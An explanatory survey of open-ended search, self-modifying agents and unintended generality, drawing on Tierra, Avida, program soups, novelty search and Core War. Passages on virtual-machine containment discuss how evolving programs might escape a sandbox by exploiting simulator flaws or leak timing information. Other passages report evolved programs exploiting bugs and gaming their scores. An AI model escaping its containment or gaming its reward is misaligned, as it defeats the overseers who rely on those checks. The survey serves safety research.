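# Open-ended search and self-modifying agents as routes to unintended generality

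## What open-ended search is and what unintended generality would mean

Open-ended search is a family of computational methods designed to keep producing new and increasingly complex results instead of stopping at one solution. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, apply the term to any such search, whether its algorithm imitates evolution or adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce an error. Related research builds AI agents that rewrite parts of themselves. Both raise the concern in AI safety that a system might become competent at far more than its designers intended, and that nobody may be able to predict how far its competence will extend.

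### From evolutionary algorithms to open-ended search

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm repeats a short loop of variation, scoring and selection. Suppose an engineer wants a controller that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate controllers, nearly all of which make the robot fall over. In the variation step, it makes altered copies of them by changing a few numbers at random or by mixing two candidates. It then runs every candidate in the simulator and scores it using a rule called the fitness function, which might measure the distance the robot covers. In the selection step, it keeps the high scorers as parents for the next round and discards the rest. After enough rounds the robot may walk, although no step of the loop contains any knowledge about walking.

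Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, write that most search algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck. By contrast, they treat life on Earth as a single run of one algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. No program had come close to that when they wrote, and even searches designed to diverge stopped producing anything new fairly quickly.

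Open-ended search can drop the loop's fixed goal. For example, Lehman and Stanley's novelty search gives offspring to candidates that behave differently from all earlier ones, regardless of how well they walk. Open-ended search can also keep an archive of earlier results from which it can branch again. A candidate with no present use then remains available as a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it.

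The hardest change is to have the search create new problems as well as solutions. A search over a fixed problem eventually runs out of new things to find, because a robot has only so many interesting ways to walk and a maze only so many corners to visit. In nature, solutions create new problems. Stanley and colleagues point out that trees, once a solution to the problem of survival, made giraffes possible. In 2017, Brant and Stanley built a small version of this with one population of mazes and another of neural networks that navigate them. A maze could reproduce only if some network solved it, and a network only if it solved some maze. The mazes grew more complex, and the networks continued to solve them. Stanley and colleagues speculate that a billion years of computing might yield mazes the size of the solar system, but they leave open whether that would satisfy the most ambitious idea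 of open-endedness. Even after such a run, the networks might be good only at solving mazes.

### A formal definition

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully agreed on how to define open-ended evolution. In one approach, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any point, it will later produce something that observer considers new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tightened this definition into two conditions.

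In their set-up, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

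Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, whatever the observer knows at time t, there is always a later artifact that is even harder to predict (novelty), and seeing more of the history always improves the prediction of any given artifact (learnability). Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads another laboratory's papers. To someone who knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict and quantum mechanics is harder still, but each paper helps with the next. A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and then has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but learnability fails because the earlier channels do not help to predict the next one.

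For example, a marker in a random walk moves one step left or right at random each second, and the observer always guesses that it will stay at the last position seen. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss for position T after seeing t positions is exactly T − t. After three positions, it is 2 for the fifth position and 97 for the hundredth. After four, it is 1 and 96. The expected loss is always higher for later positions and lower after more observations, so both conditions hold forever.

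Yet nothing in the random walk gets better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) generalise this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, arguing that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that improves its performance. Hughes and colleagues leave "interestingness" to the observer's choice of loss, so they could answer that nobody would choose to track a randomly moving marker. That seems right, but then whether a system counts as open-ended depends mostly on the choice of loss.

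Zhu and Van Roy measure useful information instead. Their "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. They define an environment as open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing at least in proportion to time. Their example amounts to an endless row of switches, each with an unknown value. Most of the values are negative and roughly one in six is positive. The agent can turn on any finite set of switches, and it receives their total value plus noise. However many good switches it has found, it can get more reward only by learning about others. This definition tracks capability, which is what matters for the worry about generality, but so far it covers only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. The definition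 by Hughes and colleagues applies much more broadly, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) bases its safety analysis on it.

Neither definition mentions breadth. Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human experts, because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. It is also narrow, since it plays only Go. Whether it counts as open-ended depends on the observer, since an oracle with a perfect Go strategy would find nothing novel, and an average player would at some point stop learning. In 2024 they classed large pretrained models, such as language models, as broad but not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed body of data cannot endlessly surprise an observer who has modelled that data. They concede that regular retraining and the use of context weaken this argument,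 and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* places language models with added memory on a continuum between static and open-ended systems. Hughes and colleagues hold that combining breadth with open-endedness is the way to superhuman AI. The novelty condition also makes growing unpredictability part of the definition, at least for an observer who stops learning, which matters to anyone trying to forecast a run.

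### Agents that edit themselves

The large pretrained models just mentioned are called foundation models. On its own, such a model turns an input into an output and keeps nothing between calls. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an agent as the numerical weights of a foundation model together with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In a coding agent, the prompts might be standing instructions, the memory might be notes on earlier attempts, the tools might be a file editor and a command line, and the control logic might be the routine that decides when to run tests and when to stop.

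Self-modification means that a system durably changes some part of itself. Material that merely passes through the model's context during one task does not count. The change can fall on any of these:

- the scaffold, which an agent can edit quickly and reversibly, for instance by rewriting a prompt or adding a tool;
- the weights, where Ren and colleagues describe change as slower and more expensive but also more stable, with effects across everything the model does;
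- the improvement procedure, meaning whatever decides which changes to make and which to keep.

Systems differ most on the last item. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that edits its own code, cannot change the outer loop that maintains the archive and selects parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the part that performs tasks and the part that proposes modifications into one editable program, so the modifying part can also rewrite itself.

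Self-modification and open-ended search are separate properties. An agent that tunes its own prompt to raise one test score modifies itself without being open-ended, and the maze experiment generates problems without any network rewriting the procedure that breeds it. But self-modification can lead to open-ended search. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses a scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues in which change within a fixed model of a system is only variation, while open-ended novelty requires changing the model itself, or even the concepts used to write it. An agent that gives itself a new tool comes close to this. Ren and colleagues make a similar point in terms of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which normally assumes a fixed set of actions. They point out that an edit to the scaffold can enlarge that set, so the agent faces a different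 decision problem.

### Generality, and when it is unintended

Generality here means competence at tasks and in domains that played no part in a system's training or selection. The word covers at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The most modest form of generality is transfer within a domain, as when an agent that has learned several board games picks up another. Transfer across domains is a larger step, since practice at board games would have to help with, say, writing or proving theorems. Human-level breadth is competence across most or all of the cognitive work that people do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adds that general intelligence in the human sense requires proficiency in each ability as well as breadth.

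Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a scale that fits these distinctions. G.1 is mastery of a single task, where they place AlphaGo. G.2 covers a set of closely related tasks, G.3 several different domains, G.4 the majority of human cognitive domains and G.5 all of them. They proposed the scale because an influential earlier scheme, by Morris and colleagues, sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general". The scale measures what an agent can do but not how it learned to do it, so an agent trained separately on ten domains counts as broad even though it has transferred nothing between them.

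Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates "system-centric" generalization, in which a situation is new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalization, in which it is new to both the system and its developer. He does so because a system may handle a situation that is new to it only because its developer foresaw the situation and wrote in the answer.

Unintended generality is generality that the designers neither aimed at nor predicted. For example, a team might select agents on programming scores and find that they have also become much better at negotiation, which nobody expected. The term doesn't cover a company that sets out to train a general assistant and gets one, or a team that correctly forecasts that selecting agents on programming scores will also improve their mathematics. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes how unintended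 generality might arise. Optimizing a sophisticated enough system for a task such as predicting text could produce internal planning based on a broad model of the world. The designers might not expect this, and they might be unable to tell whether it had happened.

Building a self-modifying agent on a foundation model makes it harder to measure how much generality the search added. A language model can write a legal essay before any search begins, so that ability should not be counted as a result of the search. A fair test compares the agent at the end of a run with the same foundation model in its starting scaffold, on tasks that don't count toward the selection score.

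An analytic bound is a limit on what a search can reach, proved from the search's description before it runs. Such a bound could let designers rule out some surprises. Zhu and Van Roy prove a simple one. If an agent chooses from a finite list of n actions, the bit-equivalent of any reward it attains is at most log n, because that much information is enough to identify any action on the list. With 1,024 actions, the ceiling is ten bits, whatever the learning algorithm and however long it runs. The same reasoning applies to an agent that may write any program of up to a million characters, but if there are a hundred characters to choose from, the ceiling is over six million bits, which is too high to exclude any of the abilities people worry about.

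### Clune's argument for AI-generating algorithms

The question is somewhat urgent because Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that search of this kind could produce general AI, by which he means AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. He contrasts two paths. On the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to fit them together. On the other, an AI-generating algorithm learns as much of this as possible automatically. This approach rests on what he calls three pillars: learning the network architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments. The third was the least studied in 2019, and Clune thought it was the hardest.

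He gives two main reasons to think this could work. The first is that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning. For example, researchers spent years designing features for computer vision by hand, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features did better. The second is that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind.

The second reason shows that open-ended search can produce general intelligence, but not that it is likely to. Evolution is a single case, and by Clune's account it took unfathomable amounts of computation. He bets that researchers can abstract what mattered in evolution and use orders of magnitude less, but he cannot show it. He thought, with high uncertainty, that this path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first. Since then, broad capabilities have come mainly from foundation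 models trained on human data, not from a search that began with nothing, which counts against his forecast so far. But this may make unintended generality a more pressing worry, since a self-modifying agent can now start from a model that is already broad.

Clune distinguishes his proposal, AI-generating algorithms, from open-ended search. An AI-generating algorithm built only to pass the Turing test would stop once it succeeded, and an open-ended algorithm might produce new music forever without becoming intelligent. A project of the kind he describes would aim at general AI, so its success would not be fully unintended, but the timing could be a surprise. Clune thinks that someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computation after similar runs had produced little of interest, and that the first scientist to do so may not know until afterwards. He considered this unlikely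 to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand. Evolution, his one existing example, did not aim at general intelligence. Selection acted on survival and reproduction, and general intelligence was one of the results.

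## Tierra, Avida and random program soups: self-replicating programs

Researchers in artificial life have tried to put computer programs under selection for survival and reproduction alone. The best-known attempt is Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray filled with programs that copy themselves. Most evolutionary software of the time used a separate procedure to score and copy candidates. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because the designer must decide in advance what counts as success.

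### How Tierra works

Tierra's programs share a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns. A run starts with one hand-written, 80-instruction ancestor. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length from their addresses, and reserves a free block of that length. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and splits off the copy as a new program with its own processor. The first replication takes 839 steps.

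Once the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It mostly removes the oldest, but a program that keeps causing errors is deleted sooner. Bits flip at random in the soup and during copying, so some copies differ from their parents. Nothing in Tierra scores the programs. A variant becomes common if it leaves more copies than its rivals before the reaper deletes it. Ray still had some influence over selection, because he chose how to share out processor time. If every program gets the same amount, short programs have an advantage, since they have less to copy.

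A program can write only to its own memory and to the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can run instructions anywhere. To jump to another piece of code, it searches for the nearest matching pattern instead of using a numbered address. These two rules made parasites possible. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the copy procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. A single flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second, and the mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring lack the copy procedure, but they can run the one belonging to a nearby host. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and other types followed:

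| Length in instructions | Ray's term | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Runs its own copy procedure |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure |
| 79 | Immune host | Copies itself, while 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| 51 | Parasite | Persists alongside the immune hosts |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Takes over the processor of any parasite that runs its code |
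| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Copies itself only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheater | Sits between two social programs and captures the processor that passes between them |

Programs that could copy themselves without help also became shorter. The shortest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Ray told the Messenger that he had no idea Tierra would produce all these types.

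### Avida and the EQU function

Avida is a similar platform that can also reward programs for doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to test whether a complex ability can evolve without simpler ones. In their main experiment, a program received extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled its processing time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings, outputting a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, and the shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

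Each population started with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but could not perform any of the nine functions. After roughly 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU was rewarded. None of them evolved it, although they produced almost twice as many different programs. The researchers also withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in every possible combination. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, at least once for each combination. EQU therefore depended on rewards for simpler functions as stepping stones, but not on any particular one or pair of them.

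Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful. In one population whose history the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line, and 18 of those changes had lowered fitness. The change just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried that version. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it. They found the same dependence in three of the 23 successful populations. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded these lines.

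The evolutionary path to EQU was very hard to predict, and EQU appeared after anywhere from 51 to 721 genetic changes. But it was not an unintended ability, because the researchers had chosen to reward it. The experiment also shows that repeated runs can make a search somewhat predictable. Nobody could have told which populations would evolve EQU, but after 50 runs it was reasonable to expect about half of any further runs under the same conditions to succeed.

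### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both start with a replicator that a person wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators would arise without one. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs were in an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the software joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves again. The code could overwrite any part of the joined pair, so both programs could change. The system had no fitness function and no built-in copying of whole programs.

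The team detected takeovers by replicators by compressing the soup, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Their measure, high-order entropy, is the information per byte estimated from byte frequencies alone, minus the compressed size per byte. It is close to zero for noise and jumps when a replicator takes over. Such a jump occurred within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

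Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. They tested two other explanations, that a soup contains a replicator from the start and that random mutation produces one. Replicators took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs, and takeovers were about as frequent with mutation switched off as with it on.

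Two years later, a team that included some of the same researchers came to a different view. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests single programs, so they could separate the first appearance of a replicator from its spread. Using several methods, they counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding one:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
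|---|---|
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further useful byte value made common | 94,000 |

Interaction therefore did better than plain random sampling, but worse than random sampling from a better mix of bytes. The comparison is slightly unfair, because choosing the mix took some knowledge of the language. Still, it shows that interaction is not an unusually powerful way of finding replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts an older result consistent with this, in which John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search. Interaction does explain the takeover, because a replicator cannot spread through a soup whose programs never interact.

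If one random program in 29 million is a replicator, a soup of 131,072 random programs will contain one at the start in about one run out of 220. The chances vary greatly between languages. In a version of Forth that permits a one-byte replicator, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw takeovers in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, they saw none after billions of executions, although a hand-written replicator often took over when they inserted it. The shortest one they could write had 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. They think the length of the shortest replicator strongly affects how likely one is to arise. Researchers can make these forecasts because they can test for replicators, but there is no comparable test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

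### Searches guided by foundation models

More recent work uses foundation models to steer the search. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, searched over the rules of simulated worlds instead of over the programs within one world. Their software runs a world, turns it into a series of images, and has a pretrained vision model convert each image into a vector of numbers, v. One of their methods looks for worlds that keep changing by choosing the rules that minimise

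E[ max over T′ < T of ⟨v(T), v(T′)⟩ ],

where the inner product ⟨ , ⟩ measures the similarity of two images and E averages over the times T. In other words, the method compares each image with the most similar earlier one and favours worlds in which even that one looks different. It turned up cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple local rules, that the team considers open-ended in the way that Conway's Game of Life is. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on this approach and notes that researchers increasingly use foundation models to drive open-ended search, because these models can represent what people find interesting. But this kind of search measures only novelty, not capability.

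Core War gives more direct evidence on generality. In this 1984 game, programs called warriors share one memory and try to crash each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and revise warriors. In each round, the search evolves a new warrior to defeat the winners of all earlier rounds, so the task keeps changing. Within a round, it keeps an archive of the best warriors of different types, grouped by how many threads they start and how much memory they use.

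When the researchers evolved each warrior against a single human-written opponent, the warriors became specialists. As a group, they could defeat or tie with 96% of 294 human-written warriors, but each could do so against only 28% on average. When evolution ran for many rounds with changing opponents, the new warriors did increasingly well against human-written warriors they had not faced before, and one defeated or tied with about 85% of them.

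This is transfer within a single game, the most modest form of generality, and the researchers were looking for it. They were surprised that separate runs converged on similar behaviour, although the code remained as varied as before. The convergence was weak, and they detected it only by combining many runs. They also found that a simple statistical model could predict 46% of the variation in generality from a warrior's source code, without running any battles. Such a model could help to screen programs, but it requires a finished warrior, so it cannot be used to predict what a run will produce before the run starts.

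### Activity statistics and stagnation

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a way to measure whether an evolving system keeps producing successful novelties. Each component, such as a genotype, has a counter that goes up for as long as the component persists. For comparison, the researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the model in which births and deaths occur at the same rate but at random. If a component lasts longer than the shadow predicts, it probably survived because it is useful. Their method tracks how much of this adaptive activity occurs and whether it keeps growing.

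In 1998, Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder applied these statistics to two artificial worlds, Echo and Bugs, and to the fossil record. Adaptive activity kept growing in the fossil record but was absent or bounded in the artificial worlds. In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that his own artificial world, Geb, passed the test for unbounded activity. Passing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistics measure how long components last, not what they can do.

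Ray's own results also point to stagnation. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, describes eight runs that started with an 82-instruction ancestor and favoured short programs. The smallest programs they produced had between 23 and 43 instructions. Some of the longer programs were the most efficient per instruction copied, because they had evolved what human programmers call loop unrolling. The ancestor checked whether it had finished after every instruction it copied, while the most efficient programs copied three instructions between checks. This is an impressive result, since Ray had not built it in, but letting the system run longer brought no significant further evolution. Ray (1996), in *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, was still planning a much larger version of Tierra, hoping to get substantially more complex programs.

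Ray argued that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because instruction sets similar to Tierra's can express any computation. But the fact that a program can exist doesn't mean selection will favour it. In a soup where only copying matters, a 22-instruction program that copies itself quickly will usually outcompete a longer one that can also do arithmetic. Universality does make it harder to rule out outcomes in advance, and *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2022) cites work that treats undecidability as a condition for open-ended evolution.

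Surprise is much better documented in these systems than generality. In 2018, Joel Lehman and many colleagues published a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, including cases in which evolving programs exploited simulator bugs or earned high scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the score. Such results show that designers often fail to foresee what a search will find, even in a small system they wrote themselves. But an unforeseen solution can be very narrow. Tierra's parasites were unintended, and all they could do was reproduce. The Core War warriors had some generality, but it was intended and confined to the game. None of these systems showed unintended generality in the sense that matters for AI safety.

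These systems may just have been too small. Ray did much of his development work on a laptop that executed about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour. But nobody has shown that scale would make the difference, and the plateaus in Ray's runs suggest that more computing time alone would not have been enough for Tierra.

### The virtual machine as a container

In 1991 Ray was already warning that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could escape and produce viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. To prevent this, he ran his programs only on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Tierra's programs use an instruction set that no physical processor can execute, so on a real computer they are just data, like the text in a word-processor file.

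The argument became more important when Ray proposed to connect Tierra installations on thousands of computers over the internet. In *Containment*, Ray (1995) explained that the evolving programs would never use the real network directly. If a program executed a send instruction, the simulator would interpret it and pass the data to another Tierra installation. *Network Tierra FAQ* adds that the programs could not reach the disk or any memory outside their own block, and that the system would replace any address they requested with that of the closest participating machine. Ray compared the simulator to a mail program. He wrote that people are unpredictable and sometimes malicious, but their messages cause no problems on the network because they are only data.

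For this to work, the simulator must not evolve and must have no exploitable flaws. Ray could guarantee the first by design, since mutations affect only the soup. The second is much harder to establish. The Morris worm, Ray's own comparison, had spread across the internet in 1988 partly through a flaw in sendmail, a widely used mail program. Anecdotes about digital evolution show that evolution is also good at finding flaws in simulators, although turning such a flaw into working code on the host computer would be a much larger step. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

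Participants at the first Tierra workshop worried more about people misusing the network than about programs escaping, which none of them thought realistic. An outsider could flood the network with programs designed to do other work, such as breaking codes. The participants also noticed that evolving programs could measure how fast a remote Tierra installation was running. This timing might reveal when someone was using that computer, so a virtual machine can leak information even if no program escapes from it.

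In their 2024 soup experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also simulated the Z80, a real processor. Replicators arose from random bytes there too, and more capable ones repeatedly replaced earlier ones. Ray thought real machine code might be too brittle to support much evolution, since almost any mutation breaks a program, but these results make that less reassuring. The Z80 replicators consisted of instructions that a physical Z80 could execute, so only the simulator kept them contained.

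*Digital Red Queen* makes much the same argument about Core War as Ray does, since the warriors are written for an artificial machine and cannot run outside it. But the language model that writes them is outside the sandbox, and the paper suggests using the same method for real cybersecurity and drug design, where the results would be useful only if people took them out of the simulator. Ray's argument therefore works best for programs that have no use outside their simulator.

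## Novelty search and Picbreeder: the stepping-stone argument

Ray's Tierra had no fitness function, but its runs still stalled. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search does use a score, which rewards new behaviour instead of progress towards a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they found that novelty search solved some problems far more often than a search aimed at solving them. Their explanation is that the steps towards a result often look nothing like the result. If so, it may also be impossible to predict where such a search will go.

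### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, which is a list of numbers recording what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where the robot finished. Each round then has five steps:

1. The algorithm makes altered copies of the current parents.
2. It runs every candidate and records its behaviour description.
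3. It looks through the current population and an archive of earlier candidates for the k that behaved most similarly, and averages the distances to them. This average is the novelty score.
4. It adds a candidate to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
5. It makes the highest scorers the parents of the next round.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

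where d₁ is the distance from x's behaviour to the most similar other behaviour, d₂ the distance to the next most similar, and so on.

For example, suppose that k is 2, the threshold is 3, and three earlier robots finished at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). Robot P finishes at (3, 4). Its two nearest neighbours are 3 and 4 units away, so it scores the average, 3.5, and enters the archive. Robot Q finishes at (1, 0), which is 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, and scores 1.5. If the exit is at (1, 2), Q finished closer to it, so a search for the exit would score Q higher than P, while novelty search scores P higher. A behaviour's score falls when the search repeats it. If another robot finishes at (3, 4) in the next round, it scores only 1.5, because its nearest neighbour is now P, at distance 0.

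Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is more efficient than trying everything, because many neural networks produce the same behaviour, leaving far fewer behaviours than networks to explore. They also combined novelty search with NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The search therefore tends to find simple behaviours first, and once it has used them up, it can find new ones only by making the networks more complex.

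### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search with a deceptive objective, a score that leads the search away from the result its designers want. Their maze robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. In the comparison runs, NEAT scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished. The mazes had dead ends that ran towards the exit, so a robot stuck in one of them scored well. On the hard map, a lineage had to pass through much lower scores before it could reach the exit. As a control, they also ran NEAT with parents chosen at random.

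| Map | Novelty search | Closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium map, novelty search was also about three times faster, needing 18,274 evaluations on average against 56,334 for the search that aimed at the exit. On the hard map, aiming at the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. All other settings were the same, so the difference must come from the score.

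The pair then tried a two-legged robot in a physics simulator. One search rewarded distance walked, and the other, novelty search, rewarded any new pattern of movement, including new ways of falling over. Over 50 runs of each, the best robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from the distance search. The best single results were 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for the distance search.

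Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. On the map without outer walls, for example, robots could score well by leaving the maze and wandering off in slightly different directions, and hardly any runs produced a robot that could navigate it. Novelty search can also fall short on more suitable problems. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared it with random sampling as a way of finding distinct behaviours in robot swarms. Random sampling did better in some of the comparisons, including all those that used a pretrained image network to describe behaviour.

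### Picbreeder and the attempt to aim at its images

Picbreeder was a website, launched in 2008, where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and output the brightness or colour there. The site showed a user 15 pictures, the user picked one or more as parents, and NEAT produced the next 15. Users could publish a picture, and anyone could breed from it. The published pictures worked as an archive, selected by human taste rather than by a novelty score.

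A picture of a skull became the standard example. It appeared after 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The people who selected those ancestors were not trying to breed a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six Picbreeder images into targets. They used the same kind of network and version of NEAT as Picbreeder, but replaced the human users with a score for similarity to the target. They made 20 attempts at each image, each with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

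| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts | Connections in the original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | – |

NEAT and these networks can produce a skull, since they had already done so. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would make things worse, because the early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye and would therefore score even lower. They also checked that their score worked in an easy case, where they supplied the right wiring for the simple pattern and left only five connection weights to find, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

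But the comparison is not quite fair, because Woolley and Stanley picked their targets afterwards from the thousands of interesting images that Picbreeder's users had found. Finding one particular image is much harder than finding something that somebody will like. They write that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a human user, so Picbreeder could not have produced a skull on request either. They respond that a search deserves credit for consistently producing interesting things, even if it never produces the same thing twice. That is reasonable, but it is a different test from finding a chosen image.

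The failure also depends on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull almost perfectly using gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. They first had to rearrange the Picbreeder network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original wiring. So the skull was a deceptive objective for NEAT, but not for every method that aims at it.

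### The argument in steps

Lehman, Stanley and Woolley use these results to argue for searching without fixed objectives. With one more step, their reasoning becomes an argument that such searches are unpredictable:

1. The intermediate results that lead to an ambitious result often do not resemble it.
2. A score for closeness to the goal therefore tends to discard the stepping stones that lead there.
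3. A search that keeps whatever is new or interesting preserves more of them, so it can reach results that a search aimed at the goal would miss.
4. When a stepping stone appears, nobody can tell what it will lead to.
5. Therefore, designers cannot predict what a search without an objective will reach.

Decent evidence supports the claims about discarded stepping stones. The hard maze is a clear example. In Avida, the EQU function never evolved when it was the only function rewarded, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made less progress when its researchers removed its archive. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the problem should get worse as goals become more ambitious, because a score gives less useful guidance the further away its goal is.

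These results support the claim that objective-free search finds more, at least on deceptive problems. The claim that it finds things nobody could predict is separate, and either can be true without the other. A program that tries every code on a four-digit lock will find the right one, but anyone can list in advance everything it will try. A marker that moves left or right at random is unpredictable but discovers nothing. On the hard map, novelty search found far more than objective-based search but was still predictable in one respect, since after 39 successes in 40 runs anyone would expect the next run to succeed.

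The weak point in the argument is the inference that if we can't tell where a stepping stone leads, we can't tell what the search will reach. We can know the full range of destinations without being able to predict the path. Nobody could have said which lineage of robots would solve the maze, or by what route, but the designers knew before the first run that every robot would finish somewhere on the map.

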